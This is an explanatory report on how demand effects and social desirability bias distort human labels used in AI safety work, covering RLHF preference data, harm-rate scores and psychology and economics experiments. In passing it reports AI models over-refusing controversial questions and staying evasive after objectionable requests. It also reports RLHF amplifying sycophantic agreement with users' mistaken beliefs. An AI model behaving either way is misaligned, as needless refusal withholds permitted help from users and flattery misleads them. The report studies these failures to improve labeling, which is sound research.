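# Demand effects and social desirability in human judgments for AI safety

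## What are demand effects and social desirability bias, and where do they enter AI safety work?

A demand effect is a change in a person's answer caused by their belief about what the questioner wants. Social desirability bias is a change caused by the wish to appear decent or competent, whatever the questioner wants. Psychologists and survey researchers have studied both since the mid-twentieth century. Both matter for AI safety because developers rely on people to say which model outputs are harmful, choose between model answers, and attack models in search of failures (red-teaming). This report calls the people who give such judgments labelers (some sources say annotators or raters) and the person or company that commissions the work the requester.

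A labeler might be asked to choose the better of two chatbot answers to a user who wants to know which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Answer A declines to discuss toxic gases and refers the user to a poison hotline. Answer B names the combinations and explains why to keep them apart. The labeler privately thinks B is better, since it could prevent an accident. But the instructions open with a line about making AI safer, and the winning answer in every worked example is a refusal. If the labeler concludes that the requester likes refusals and therefore picks A, the choice shows a demand effect. Without the opening line and the lopsided examples, the labeler may still pick A because of social desirability bias, since approving an answer full of chemistry feels like something a careless person would do.

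Here both pressures favor A, which makes them hard to tell apart. They would be easier to tell apart if the requester had complained that its models refuse too much, because the wish to please would then favor B while the wish to look responsible would still favor A. Few researchers have tested either pressure directly on safety labelers, so the evidence that labelers feel them comes mostly from laboratory experiments and surveys with other people.

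### Demand characteristics

The psychiatrist Martin Orne became interested in the subject through hypnosis, because he wanted to know how much of a hypnotized person's behavior was plain cooperation. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) defined demand characteristics as "the totality of cues which convey an experimental hypothesis to the subject". The cues include campus rumors, the recruiting notice, the experimenter's manner and the laboratory itself. The procedure is also a cue, because anyone who takes the same test twice, with some treatment in between, can guess that the researcher expects a change.

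Orne attributed this to participants wanting the study to succeed and wanting to be a "good subject". When he asked acquaintances to do him a favor and then requested five push-ups, they asked why, but others who had first been asked to take part in an experiment asked where to do them. In another trial he gave people a stack of some 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, took away their watches and told them to keep working until he came back. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. Even when a card told them to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next, people went on for several hours, and said afterwards that they had taken it for an endurance test or something similar.

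Orne called this work highly informal, with three or four people in a group. He ran a more careful experiment on sensory deprivation with Karl Scheibe. Participants spent four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich, so nobody was deprived of anything. One group had a red panic button. The ten people in the other group had no button and knew they were controls. The groups differed in the direction Orne had predicted on 13 of 14 measures, and six of those differences were significant at a lenient 10 percent level. Cues that the experiment would be frightening, such as the panic button, had produced some of the supposed effects of sensory deprivation.

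Orne suspected that cues work best when they convey an experiment's purpose without being obvious. Participants who become fully aware of what the experimenter hopes for may try so hard to be honest that they err in the opposite direction. Orne also thought that most of the response to cues was not conscious. This matters for labeling because a labeler who has absorbed the requester's view may sincerely report it as their own.

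Corneille and Lush, in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, extend the idea beyond the laboratory by adopting a definition from late in Orne's career, which covers the cues and mutual role expectations in any social context. Paid labeling is one such context. They also separate things that Orne had treated together: whether participants guess the hypothesis correctly, guess wrongly or form no guess, and whether they are then motivated to comply or resist. They stress that demand can change what people experience as well as what they report. If so, asking labelers whether they answered sincerely will reveal little about whether demand affected their answers. Corneille and Lush cite an experiment by Nichols and Maner in which participants were told the hypothesis at the start, and none admitted afterwards to having known it.

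### Roles, self-presentation and neighboring effects

Psychologists who followed Orne sorted participants into four roles. The good subject tries to confirm the suspected hypothesis, and the negativistic subject tries to undermine it. The apprehensive subject worries about being evaluated and tries to make a good impression. The faithful subject does the task as instructed, regardless of its purpose. These roles are useful terms, but they don't explain well who does what. Christensen, in *Positive Self-Presentation*, reviewed the attempts to validate them and found conclusive support for none. He proposed instead a single main motive, self-presentation, which means managing the impression one's answers make. On that view, people help the experimenter only when helping makes them look good.

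The proposal is simple, but it blurs the distinction between two motives that a requester needs to tell apart. Changing the instructions should shift the answers of labelers who follow the requester's wishes, but it may have little effect on labelers who are protecting their own image. In Nichols and Maner's experiment, participants who scored higher on a social desirability scale were less likely to respond in line with the hypothesis, which hints that the motives are distinct. A mixture of roles also makes averages misleading, because equal numbers of helpful and defiant labelers would spread the answers out without changing the mean.

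A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by how the same content is worded or arranged. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites the classic example of people choosing differently when they read "90% survival rate" instead of "10% mortality rate". Framing can change people's answers even if they have no idea what the questioner wants and no one else will see their answers. But the same wording can also suggest what the questioner wants. "Is this answer dangerous?" directs attention to danger and hints that the questioner is looking for it.

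Being observed is distinct from both demand effects and social desirability bias. A labeler who knows that a supervisor will read the answers has more reason to please and to look respectable, but people can feel both pressures when alone. In Orne's trials with the addition sheets, removing the one-way screen made little difference to how long people persisted. This is weak evidence because there were so few participants, but it fits the idea that they were acting more on their understanding of the task than on the presence of a watcher.

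### From a judgment to a reward or a score

Labeling produces two things, one of which is a training signal. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure that the AI company Anthropic used at the time. A crowdworker sees a prompt and two model responses and marks the more helpful or the more harmless one, depending on the task. For the harmlessness task, the workers also write the prompts, aiming to provoke bad behavior. The developers train a reward model on tens of thousands of these comparisons, known as preference data, to score new responses by how much people would like them. They then adjust the assistant to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). No person looks at most of the responses that the reward model scores, so any consistent bias in the labels affects all the scores.

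The other product is a safety score, which developers use to compare models or decide on a release. The score may be the share of outputs that labelers mark as harmful, or an Elo score, which ranks models by their wins and losses in paired comparisons. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) describes crowdworkers who chat with two models at once and pick the better response at each turn. The researchers had told them to pick the less evasive response when both were harmless. One family of models had become less helpful, and it scored worse on harmlessness partly because of this instruction.

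A requester may set a standard, and labelers who apply it are doing their job, so that instruction was not a demand characteristic in the problematic sense. In Orne's laboratory, by contrast, the researcher wanted to learn how people behave when nobody steers them. Demand effects become a problem in labeling when the requester wants the labelers' own judgment of harm but gets its own expectations back, or when labelers extend a hint beyond what the written rule covers. These cases are not always easy to tell apart from legitimate instruction. Either way, a harmlessness score can be interpreted only alongside the instructions that produced it.

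### Labelers as survey respondents

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, argue that label collection resembles a web survey closely enough for developers to borrow from survey research. In both, people read a question and choose from fixed options. Survey researchers divide answering into four steps: respondents work out what the question means, search their memory for relevant information, combine it into an answer, and fit that answer to the options. Social desirability bias enters most plainly at the last step, where respondents may edit a true answer to avoid revealing something sensitive. Beliefs about the requester can affect answers as early as the first step, since a labeler who is unsure what "harmful" covers has to guess what the requester means by it.

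Opinion questions are especially prone to these effects because respondents often have no settled view and form one on the spot from the wording, the options and the earlier questions. Ghafouri and colleagues add that people without any opinion still give one, either to be cooperative (a demand effect) or to avoid looking ignorant (social desirability bias). Questions about which answer is more appropriate or less harmful are opinion questions of this kind. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) similarly concludes from experiments on interface design that feedback reflects both people's preferences and the interface that collects them.

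Social desirability might be weaker in labeling than in surveys, because survey questions mostly concern the respondent, whereas labelers mostly judge something outside themselves. Picking a refusal reveals less about a person than admitting to drug use. But a survey has a fixed end, while labelers repeat one kind of judgment for as long as they choose to stay, and those who hope for more work have a reason to care what the requester thinks. Both points are arguments rather than measurements. Eckman and colleagues derive hypotheses about labels from survey research, on topics such as wording, item order and pre-filled answers, but none is about pleasing the requester or looking decent. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a course for survey researchers, lists social desirability and leading questions among the known problems of surveys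 and leaves open whether labels show them too.

### Why more labelers do not remove a shared bias

A simple model makes the risk precise. Suppose a labeler rates how harmful an output is. Then

rating = own judgment + shared bias + personal bias + noise

The shared bias is the shift common to everyone who reads the same instructions or has the same idea of what a responsible person would say. The personal bias is how far one labeler habitually departs from the group, for instance by being unusually strict. Noise covers slips and passing moods. Averaging over many labelers shrinks the personal bias and the noise in proportion to the square root of the number of labelers, but it doesn't reduce the shared bias.

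Suppose individual ratings of one output on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation (SD, the usual spread of answers) of 20 points, and the labelers share a bias of 5 points. With 4 labelers, the average has a standard error of 10 points, so the bias is hard to distinguish from random variation. The standard error falls to 2 points with 100 labelers and 0.2 with 10,000, but the average is still about 5 points off, and the small margin of error makes it look more accurate than it is.

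The usual statistical tools for label quality can miss a bias that labelers share. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits labeling error into the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the labeler and situational lapses. It found all three in a dataset of 500 items, in which four people per item judged whether one sentence follows from another. But its main analysis defines an error as a departure from the consensus label, so a bias that shifts everyone's answers in the same direction also shifts the consensus, and the biased answers count as correct. Checks on how often labelers agree can miss such a bias too.

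Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate how strain from disturbing material could bias labelers' choices between two answers. The same arithmetic applies to demand effects. If 20 percent of the labels come from people in the affected condition, and the condition raises their chance of choosing one kind of answer by 15 percentage points, the pooled rate of choosing that kind shifts by 3 percentage points, however many people take part. Labelers who share a workplace may also share its habits, in which case their labels provide less information than their number suggests. In the paper's example, 1,000 labelers in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent labelers. All of these values are illustrative, and nobody has measured that correlation among preference labelers.

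Some evidence from real labels suggests that errors do not simply cancel out. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent labelers from existing preference data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts, and mean ratings shifted by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They conclude that the inconsistency is directional. However, with few labelers per prompt, some majorities would flip by chance, and we cannot tell from the result what the inconsistent labelers were responding to.

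### What comparisons cancel and what they keep

Comparisons look like a remedy. A labeler who is too strict is strict about both answers, and the strictness drops out when one is set against the other. The standard Bradley-Terry model shows when this works. Give each answer a score made up of its quality in the labeler's own judgment (q), a bias common to all answers (c), and a bias w that applies only if the answer has some feature, here that it refuses (x = 1 for a refusal, 0 otherwise). The chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the scores:

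P(A over B) = σ[(q_A − q_B) + w(x_A − x_B)], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The common bias c cancels out, and w does too unless exactly one of the answers refuses. In the cleaning products example, suppose the labelers' own judgment puts the informative answer ahead by 0.4. Without any bias, they would pick the refusal 40 percent of the time. If looking responsible adds 0.5 to the refusal's appeal, they pick it 52 percent of the time, so it becomes the majority choice. A reward model that fits these choices adds 0.5 to the score of every refusal, as though people valued refusal that much for its own sake.

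Something similar happened in Anthropic's early work. Bai and colleagues report that their previous assistant often refused controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after an objectionable request. They trace this to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. For later evaluations, they told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The episode shows that labelers' preferences can shape a model's behavior, but it does not establish why these labelers preferred evasive replies. They judged helpfulness and harmlessness in separate tasks, and a worker asked only which reply is less harmful can honestly choose the evasive one.

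Users do not seem to share the crowdworkers' preference. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants reacted most negatively when they received direct refusals and least negatively when they received partial compliance. The study had different participants and a different task, so it does not directly test whether the crowdworkers were sincere, but it is evidence against treating their choices as what people in general want from a chatbot.

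Training can then amplify a small bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that moving a choice from 50 to 53 percent adds about 0.12 to the difference in reward. Training includes a penalty of strength λ that keeps the assistant close to its starting point. At the ideal optimum, the odds of the favored answer grow by a factor of e^(0.12/λ), so they more than triple when λ is 0.1.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested a similar mechanism for agreement with a user's mistaken belief. They prove that a reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers can come only from pairs that contain one of each. For each factual question with a wrong suggestion from the user, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts.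 Picking the highest-scoring of many candidate answers made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts.

These measurements were made on reward models, and the labelers' motives are still conjecture. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a labeler may prefer the answer that is kinder to the user, or may share the user's mistaken belief. If shared beliefs matter much, they expect the tilt to be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, as the crowdworkers in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* did.

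## How far do answers move when people know what the researcher wants?

Researchers can estimate how far demand effects move answers by openly stating a wish to randomly chosen participants and measuring how much the answers change. They can't observe a demand effect directly, because they can't know how the same person would have answered with no idea of the researcher's wishes. Economists call the open statement a demand treatment. If it barely changes the answers, the fainter hints in an ordinary task probably change them even less. Economists and other social scientists have tried demand treatments on players of economic games, survey respondents and participants in psychology studies, but not on safety labelers.

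### How opposed requests bracket the natural answer

The economists de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, turned this idea into a method for bounding the size of a demand effect. The natural action is what a person would do with no wish to please the experimenter. The experimenter records the natural action plus a hidden demand effect, which is the shift that comes from whatever the person has guessed about the study.

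The dictator game, in which a participant decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger, shows how demand effects can mislead an experimenter. Suppose someone would naturally give $4 out of $10 whether or not the stranger knows about the choice. In one version of the game the stranger knows, and the participant guesses that the experimenter hopes for generosity and gives $5. In another version the stranger doesn't know, and the participant guesses that the experimenter hopes for selfishness and gives nothing. The experimenter records a $5 difference between the versions when the true difference is zero, and neither version measures the $4 the participant would naturally give.

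The remedy is to add two groups. The experimenter tells one group that high answers are expected or wanted, and tells the other the same about low answers. The method then rests on two assumptions:

monotonicity: low-request average ≤ recorded average ≤ high-request average

bounding: low-request average ≤ natural average ≤ high-request average

Monotonicity means that people, on the whole, move toward a request. Bounding means that the two requests are strong enough that the natural answer lies between the answers they produce. If both conditions hold, the recorded and natural averages lie in the same interval, so the hidden demand effect cannot be larger than the width of that interval. Suppose labelers rate the harm of some outputs at 48 points after a low request, 52 with no request and 55 after a high one. The natural average is then between 48 and 55, so the recorded 52 is at most 4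 points too high or 3 points too low.

An experimenter can check monotonicity by comparing the three groups, but nobody can check bounding, because the natural average is never visible. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth use a small model to work out when it holds. A person chooses an action a to maximize

v(a) + φ × belief × a

Here v(a) is what the person gets out of the action itself, and φ is how much they care about pleasing the experimenter. The belief runs from −1 (certain that the experimenter wants low answers) to +1 (certain that the experimenter wants high ones). If φ or the belief is zero, the person takes the natural action. Hints in the task push the belief by an amount s and the open statement pushes it by t, each with a plus or minus sign for its direction, and the two combine as

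belief = (s + t) / (1 + s × t)

Suppose the task hints at high answers with s = 0.3, and the experimenter adds a request for low answers with t = −0.5. The belief becomes −0.2/0.85, or about −0.24, so the person answers below the natural level, as the method requires. With a weaker request of t = −0.2, the belief is 0.1/0.94, or about +0.11. Even the low-request group then answers above the natural level, so the interval doesn't contain it. Bounding therefore works only if the explicit request is at least as informative as the hints it competes with.

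That is easy to believe in a ten-minute survey but less obvious in a labeling project, where one added sentence would compete with long guidelines, worked examples and weeks of feedback. The model also assumes that people learn from the statement what the experimenter wants without changing their understanding of the task, and this assumption is harder to meet in labeling. Giving more money means the same thing whoever asks for it, but labelers who read that the requester expects more answers to count as harmful may conclude that "harmful" is a broader category than they had thought. That would change their natural answer, and de Quidt and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds can fail in such a case.

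### Expecting an answer and asking for it as a favor

Between May 2016 and May 2017, they ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people. About 16,000 came from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, and the rest from a panel that matched the US population on age, income, region and gender. Each participant did one of 11 standard tasks, mostly for small sums of real money.

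The researchers used two wordings. The weak one read "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will" invest, give or work more (or less) than they normally would. The strong one began "You will do us a favor if you" and asked participants to do more (or less) of the same activity. The researchers adapted the strong wording from the instructions for a 1985 bargaining experiment, which critics had attacked for telling participants what the experimenters wanted.

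The table gives the gap between the high-request and low-request groups in each task for the MTurk participants who played for money, in SDs.

| Task | Weak wording | Strong wording |
|---|---|---|
| Taking money now or in a week | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Investing at known odds | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Investing at unknown odds | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Pressing buttons, no bonus | −0.06 | 0.78 |
| Pressing buttons for a bonus | 0.08 | 0.23 |
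| Reporting coin flips, where lying pays | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Dictator game | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| Ultimatum game: making an offer | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Ultimatum game: lowest acceptable offer | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Trust game: sending money | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Trust game: returning money | 0.29 | 1.06 |
| Average | 0.13 | 0.6 |

In the dictator game, people told that the researchers expected them to be generous gave an average of 38 cents of a dollar, and those told they were expected to be stingy gave 32. With the favor wording, the averages were 43 and 25 cents. Most of the gaps under the weaker wording are too small to distinguish from zero in a single task, but the average gap is distinguishable because pooling the 11 tasks lowers its standard error to roughly 0.03.

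These gaps are between two groups that the researchers pushed in opposite directions. The gap between either group and a neutral group is smaller, about half the size if people respond equally to both requests, but they often don't. In the dictator game, a favor request to give more raised giving by 0.57 SD over the neutral group, while a request to give less lowered it by only 0.12 SD. When people divided money between now and next week, a request to leave more for next week did almost nothing, while a request to leave less had an effect of 0.33 SD.

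When the researchers asked participants afterwards what the study was meant to show, the weak and strong wordings had changed the answers by similar amounts. It therefore seems unlikely that the favor wording worked better because more people understood it. The question offered only two answers, so it did not measure how sure people were. Still, the result suggests that knowing what the researcher expects moves people much less than a direct appeal to help. In the button-pressing task, the researchers estimated that participants valued pleasing them about as much as a 20 percent increase in the bonus of one cent per 100 points.

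There is good evidence for monotonicity, the assumption that people don't move away from what the researcher asks for. In the last experiment, 999 people played the dictator game or the investment game twice, and the second time they were asked, as a favor, to shift their answer in a particular direction. About 65 percent moved in the requested direction, 30 percent didn't change their answer and 5 percent moved in the opposite direction. What psychologists call the negativistic subject, who sets out to spoil the study, seems to be rare here.

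The support for bounding is indirect. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth compared their dictator game results with five earlier studies that had made participants' choices more anonymous or placed a foreign observer in the room. These changes might alter how eager people are to please, and giving fell by about 21 percent on average. In their own experiment, giving was 17 percent lower under the stingy request than under the generous one with the weak wording, and 42 percent lower with the strong wording. So a weak statement roughly matches the average laboratory cue, but two of the five studies had effects near or beyond the strong range, which makes the strong figure the safer choice for settings with heavy cues.

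### Can people bend the result of an experiment?

Most researchers worry less about the average answer than about the difference between two groups that receive different treatments. A demand effect distorts that difference only if it is larger in one group than in the other:

recorded difference = true difference + (hidden effect in group 1 − hidden effect in group 2)

If demand shifts both groups equally, the shift cancels when they are compared, just as a bias common to both answers cancels in a paired comparison. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth found that a bonus increased button presses by 0.69 SD. Allowing for demand gave a range of 0.67 to 0.75 SD with the weak wording and 0.23 to 1.21 SD with the strong wording, so the estimated effect stayed positive in both cases.

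In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, the political scientists Mummolo and Peterson (2018) tested whether knowing the hypothesis makes the differences between experimental groups larger. They repeated five published experiments in five surveys with over 12,000 respondents. In one experiment, people read about a white supremacist group wanting to hold a rally, and half of them saw a version that stressed the group's right to free speech. In another, people chose between news stories from outlets friendly or unfriendly to their party. The other three were about attacking a democracy, welfare for an unlucky or a lazy recipient, and job applicants with typically white or African American names.

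Before each experiment, Mummolo and Peterson gave randomly chosen respondents either a hint about its purpose or the full hypothesis. Sometimes they gave different people opposite hypotheses, each with a plausible reason. In the news experiment, for instance, some read that people seek out views they agree with, and others read that people like to be open-minded. None of this made the respondents more likely to confirm what they had read. The only borderline result went against the stated hypothesis, and it did not recur when the news experiment was repeated.

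They then offered 25 cents to anyone whose answers supported the hypothesis. Averaged over all the experiments, this too made no detectable difference. But among MTurk workers, the bonus raised the effect of describing a country as a democracy by 14 percentage points, and the effect of describing a welfare recipient as lazy by 5 points, though the second increase was only borderline significant. Respondents recruited through the survey company Qualtrics did not respond to the money. Mummolo and Peterson conclude that people are mostly unable to produce demand effects in surveys. The 14-point increase suggests that some experienced online workers can produce them but normally have no reason to.

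Whether respondents can confirm a researcher's hypothesis also depends on what they would have to do. To confirm a hypothesis about two groups, a respondent has to recognize which version of the text they are reading, imagine the version that others see, and then shift their answer in the correct direction. A labeler who believes that the requester wants more outputs marked as harmful only has to mark more of them. This difficulty protects survey experiments from demand effects, but there is no reason to expect it to protect a harm rate calculated from such labels.

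In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) told participants directly which way to move their answers. They imagined an ill-intentioned researcher who tries to wipe out a well-known effect by asking for low answers in the condition where answers normally run high, and for high answers in the other. They phrased the request as a favor, printed it in red and, for the students, also played a recording of it. The participants were 236 students from a university laboratory's pool, 756 MTurk workers and 732 people from Prolific, another online recruitment service. All made eight decisions about lotteries, delayed payments and donations.

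Requests meant to undermine the results did not erase or reverse any effect with a clear direction, in any sample. When the researchers matched students' donations to a food bank dollar for dollar, the food bank received $8.62 more per student. With the requests working against this effect, the increase was still $6.20. Under such requests, people also still asked more for a lottery ticket than they would pay for it, and still overvalued long shots.

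The exception was a test of whether people are especially impatient when they could have money today, which theory suggests but earlier experiments with cash payments had not shown. Opposed requests produced no difference among the students, but they did in both of the larger online samples. The shifts there were small, and they were significant because the samples were large. Similarly small shifts could be significant in a labeling project that uses tens of thousands of ratings to test whether two models are equally safe.

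Averaged over the eight decisions, the favor request moved MTurk workers 0.15 SD up or 0.08 SD down from the neutral group, depending on which direction it asked for. It moved Prolific participants 0.10 SD in either direction. The students moved up by 0.10 SD, which was marginally significant, and did not detectably move down. The gap between opposed requests was therefore about 0.2 SD in both online samples, a third of what de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth had found with nearly the same sentence.

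*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) includes the task closest to judging harm. In it, 2,254 people on Prolific played a dictator game, judged a moral dilemma or took part in an exercise meant to change their attitudes to a social group. Some learned the hypothesis first. Knowing it changed what they believed the study was about, but there was no sign that it changed their behavior, judgments or attitudes.

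This result is useful for moral judgment, but the experiments could have missed a small effect. If participants were divided evenly, each comparison had about 375 people per group and a standard error of about 0.07 SD, enough to reliably detect only shifts of about 0.2 SD or more. The weak wording in de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth moved groups given opposite cues 0.13 SD apart, or perhaps 0.07 SD from neutral. These experiments would usually miss an effect of that size, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

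### The average and the spread

*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 effects from 52 studies in which researchers openly told participants what they expected. On average, participants shifted toward the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95 percent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). This is a small effect, somewhat larger than the average for the weak wording.

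The spread of effects is more informative than the average. The true effect in a new study would probably fall within the prediction interval, which runs from −0.46, a firm move away from the hypothesis, to 0.89, a strong move toward it. True effects vary with an SD of 0.28 between studies and 0.18 within them. If they follow a normal curve, roughly a quarter of them go against the researcher's expectation and about a fifth exceed 0.5. An effect from one task is therefore a poor guide to another, and a developer who assumes the average for a new labeling task could be wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size.

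The negative effects are hard to reconcile with the finding that only one person in 20 defied a request. Perhaps the two results come from different kinds of cue. A polite request for a favor gives people something harmless to do, whereas a hypothesis about their prejudices or gullibility may provoke them to disprove it. Orne had suspected that participants react similarly when they see too clearly what the experimenter hopes for.

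De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) give a more reassuring summary in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*. They think that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem, that bounding works well where doubts remain, and that the evidence points to a limited impact. They reached the same verdict in a December 2024 handbook chapter, *Experimenter Demand Effects*. Their opinion is informed but not independent, since de Quidt helped devise the bounding method and Vesterlund and Wilson worked on the study of the ill-intentioned researcher.

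The verdict also concerns experiments that economists design with demand effects in mind. As Winichakul and colleagues note, most published economics experiments hide the hypothesis, keep choices anonymous and pay people based on their choices. A typical labeling project has few of these protections. The requester announces the purpose, can trace each label to an account and usually doesn't pay more for an honest opinion about harm than for a convenient one.

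### Why the estimates differ

How far answers move depends a good deal on the strength of the cue. When researchers only stated a hypothesis or an expectation, the effects were close to zero or around 0.1 SD. Asking for a favor produced average gaps of 0.2 to 0.6 SD, and paying for the expected answer moved some MTurk workers who had ignored the hypothesis alone. Labeling instructions can be anywhere on this scale. A sentence about the project's goal is like stating a hypothesis. Telling labelers that they have been flagging too little is closer to a request, and their future work may depend on complying.

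Cue strength cannot explain why the favor wording had so much less effect in the study by Winichakul and colleagues. They suggest that the MTurk population had changed between 2016 and 2020, that the design differed, or that newer quality filters had removed some participants. Their request may also have had less effect because it was less specific. It asked for "a higher action", and people had to work out what that meant for the price of a lottery ticket, whereas De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth named the act, such as giving more to the other participant. If this explanation is right, a request about harm ratings should work more like the original version, because "rate more of these as harmful" also names the act.

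The split between laboratory and online settings doesn't seem to explain the differences, because the students in the ill-intentioned researcher study, who responded least, also took part online, through a procedure that imitates a laboratory session. Mummolo and Peterson argue that online surveys remove the experimenter's tone and manner, which were among the main cues in the old laboratory studies. Nobody in these experiments faced a person who wanted something from them, so the low estimates are a fair guide to labelers who work alone through a website, but a weaker guide to those who work in an office with a supervisor and a team.

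Inattention also lowers these estimates. In the surveys by Mummolo and Peterson, a third of the people who weren't told the hypothesis could pick it from a list afterwards. In the first MTurk survey, stating the hypothesis raised that share by 14 to 19 points, so about half of the people who were told it still got it wrong a few minutes later. In the experiments by de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, about 65 percent of the representative panel failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions, compared with 10 percent on MTurk. The panel members who passed responded more strongly to the requests than those who failed.

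Averaging over people who did and didn't notice a message understates its effect on those who did. If half of the participants miss the message and the overall average shifts by 0.13 SD, those who noticed it shifted by 0.26 SD on average. Labelers are more likely than survey respondents to notice such a message, because a project that depends on its guidelines will usually test whether labelers have read them.

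The task matters too, but we can't predict its effect with confidence. Button pressers without a bonus responded about 3.5 times as strongly to the favor wording as those with one, presumably because the bonus gave the others their own reason to work hard. Labelers get the same pay whichever label they choose, so in this respect they resemble the group without a bonus. But in the investment and dictator games, people who made hypothetical choices responded no more strongly than people who played for money. The stakes may have been too small to matter, or paying people may make them more eager to please.

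It is also unclear whether moral questions are especially easy to influence. The weak wording had its largest effects in games about fairness and sharing, with gaps of 0.24 to 0.29 SD. But it hardly changed how many coin flips people lied about, and learning the hypothesis did not detectably change judgments of a moral dilemma. Rating hundreds of model outputs for harm differs from all of these tasks because the labeler has to apply a vague category repeatedly.

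### From a shift in ratings to a share of flagged outputs

SDs are convenient for researchers, but a safety team usually wants to know what share of outputs its labelers flag. That share is a level, meaning an average answer rather than a difference between groups, so it includes the full demand effect. Mummolo and Peterson found that knowing a hypothesis did not change the gap between two groups, but they did not test whether asking for more or fewer flags would change the number of flags. Their null results are therefore less reassuring than they seem. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth did measure levels, by comparing average answers under opposed requests.

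To convert one into the other, suppose that harm ratings follow a normal curve and that the team flags every output above a fixed rating. If 30 percent of the outputs are flagged, the cutoff lies 0.524 SD above the mean. A demand effect that raises all ratings by d leaves the cutoff where it was, so the ratings now need to exceed their new mean by only 0.524 − d. The flagged share is

1 − Φ(0.524 − d)

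where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below z. For d = 0.13 this is 1 − Φ(0.394), or about 35 percent. For d = 0.6 it is 1 − Φ(−0.076), or about 53 percent. If the labelers think that the requester wants fewer flags, the same shifts lower the share to about 26 and 13 percent. Treating demand as a shift of the whole curve is reasonable, since the requests in the experiments by de Quidt and colleagues moved the full range of answers and hardly changed their spread.

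The result depends on how common flags are to begin with:

| Upward shift in ratings | 5% flagged at first | 30% flagged at first | 50% flagged at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 SD (weak wording) | 6.5% | 35% | 55% |
| 0.21 SD (average in the meta-analysis) | 7.6% | 38% | 58% |
| 0.6 SD (strong wording) | 15% | 53% | 73% |

When flags are rare, a small change in percentage points is a large proportional change. A shift of 0.13 SD raises a 5 percent flag rate to 6.5 percent, which a team could mistake for a 30 percent rise in harmful outputs. A shift of 0.6 SD triples the rate.

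The figures for the weak and strong wordings are closer to upper bounds than to forecasts. Both use the entire gap between answers under opposed requests, which assumes that labelers' natural answers lie at one end of the gap and their recorded answers at the other. If the natural answer lies midway and the recorded one at the upper end, the strong wording implies a shift of 0.3 SD and a flagged share of 41 percent. But the gaps are averages over 11 tasks, and the trust game's full gap of 1.06 SD would raise the share to 70 percent.

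The effect on flagging also depends on which SD is used. Everyone in the experiments faced the same task, so the SD measured how much people differ from one another. Harm ratings also vary because some outputs are much worse than others. Suppose that labelers who rate the same output differ with an SD of 20 points and that the outputs' average ratings differ with an SD of 30. All ratings together then have an SD of about 36 points. A shift of 0.6 between-person SDs is 12 points, or 0.33 of the overall SD, so it raises the flagged share from 30 to 42 percent instead of 53. The weak wording's shift of 0.13 raises it to 33 percent. A team can make this correction if it knows how much its labelers disagree about the same output. Without the correction, it will overestimate how much demand changes the flagged share.

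Comparing two models with the same labelers and instructions removes only some of the problem. Suppose one model has 30 percent of its outputs flagged and the other 10 percent, and the labelers' ratings of both rise by 0.6 of the overall SD. The flagged shares become 53 and 25 percent. The models stay in the same order, but the difference between them grows from 20 points to 28, because the same shift in ratings moves a larger share of the first model's outputs past the fixed cutoff.

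## How much do people hide on sensitive questions, and how can that be measured?

Researchers can measure a demand effect by telling people which answer the study expects. That doesn't work for social desirability bias, because people already have their own idea of a decent answer. Researchers instead compare people's answers with records of what they did, or with answers from similar people whose replies can't be traced to them.

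Comparisons with records leave little doubt that the bias exists. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, reviewed studies that checked each person's answer against an independent record. Many people who had done something disreputable denied it, while few innocent people confessed, and the pattern reversed for creditable acts such as voting. Careless answers should instead have produced errors in both directions. Among Ugandan firms that had evaded tax, 85 percent denied it. But in five decades of Norwegian surveys, answers about voting matched the official register 96 percent of the time.

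These questions are about the respondent's own conduct, sometimes including crimes, so the figures show how large the bias can be rather than how large it is likely to be among labelers.

### Deliberate impressions and self-deception

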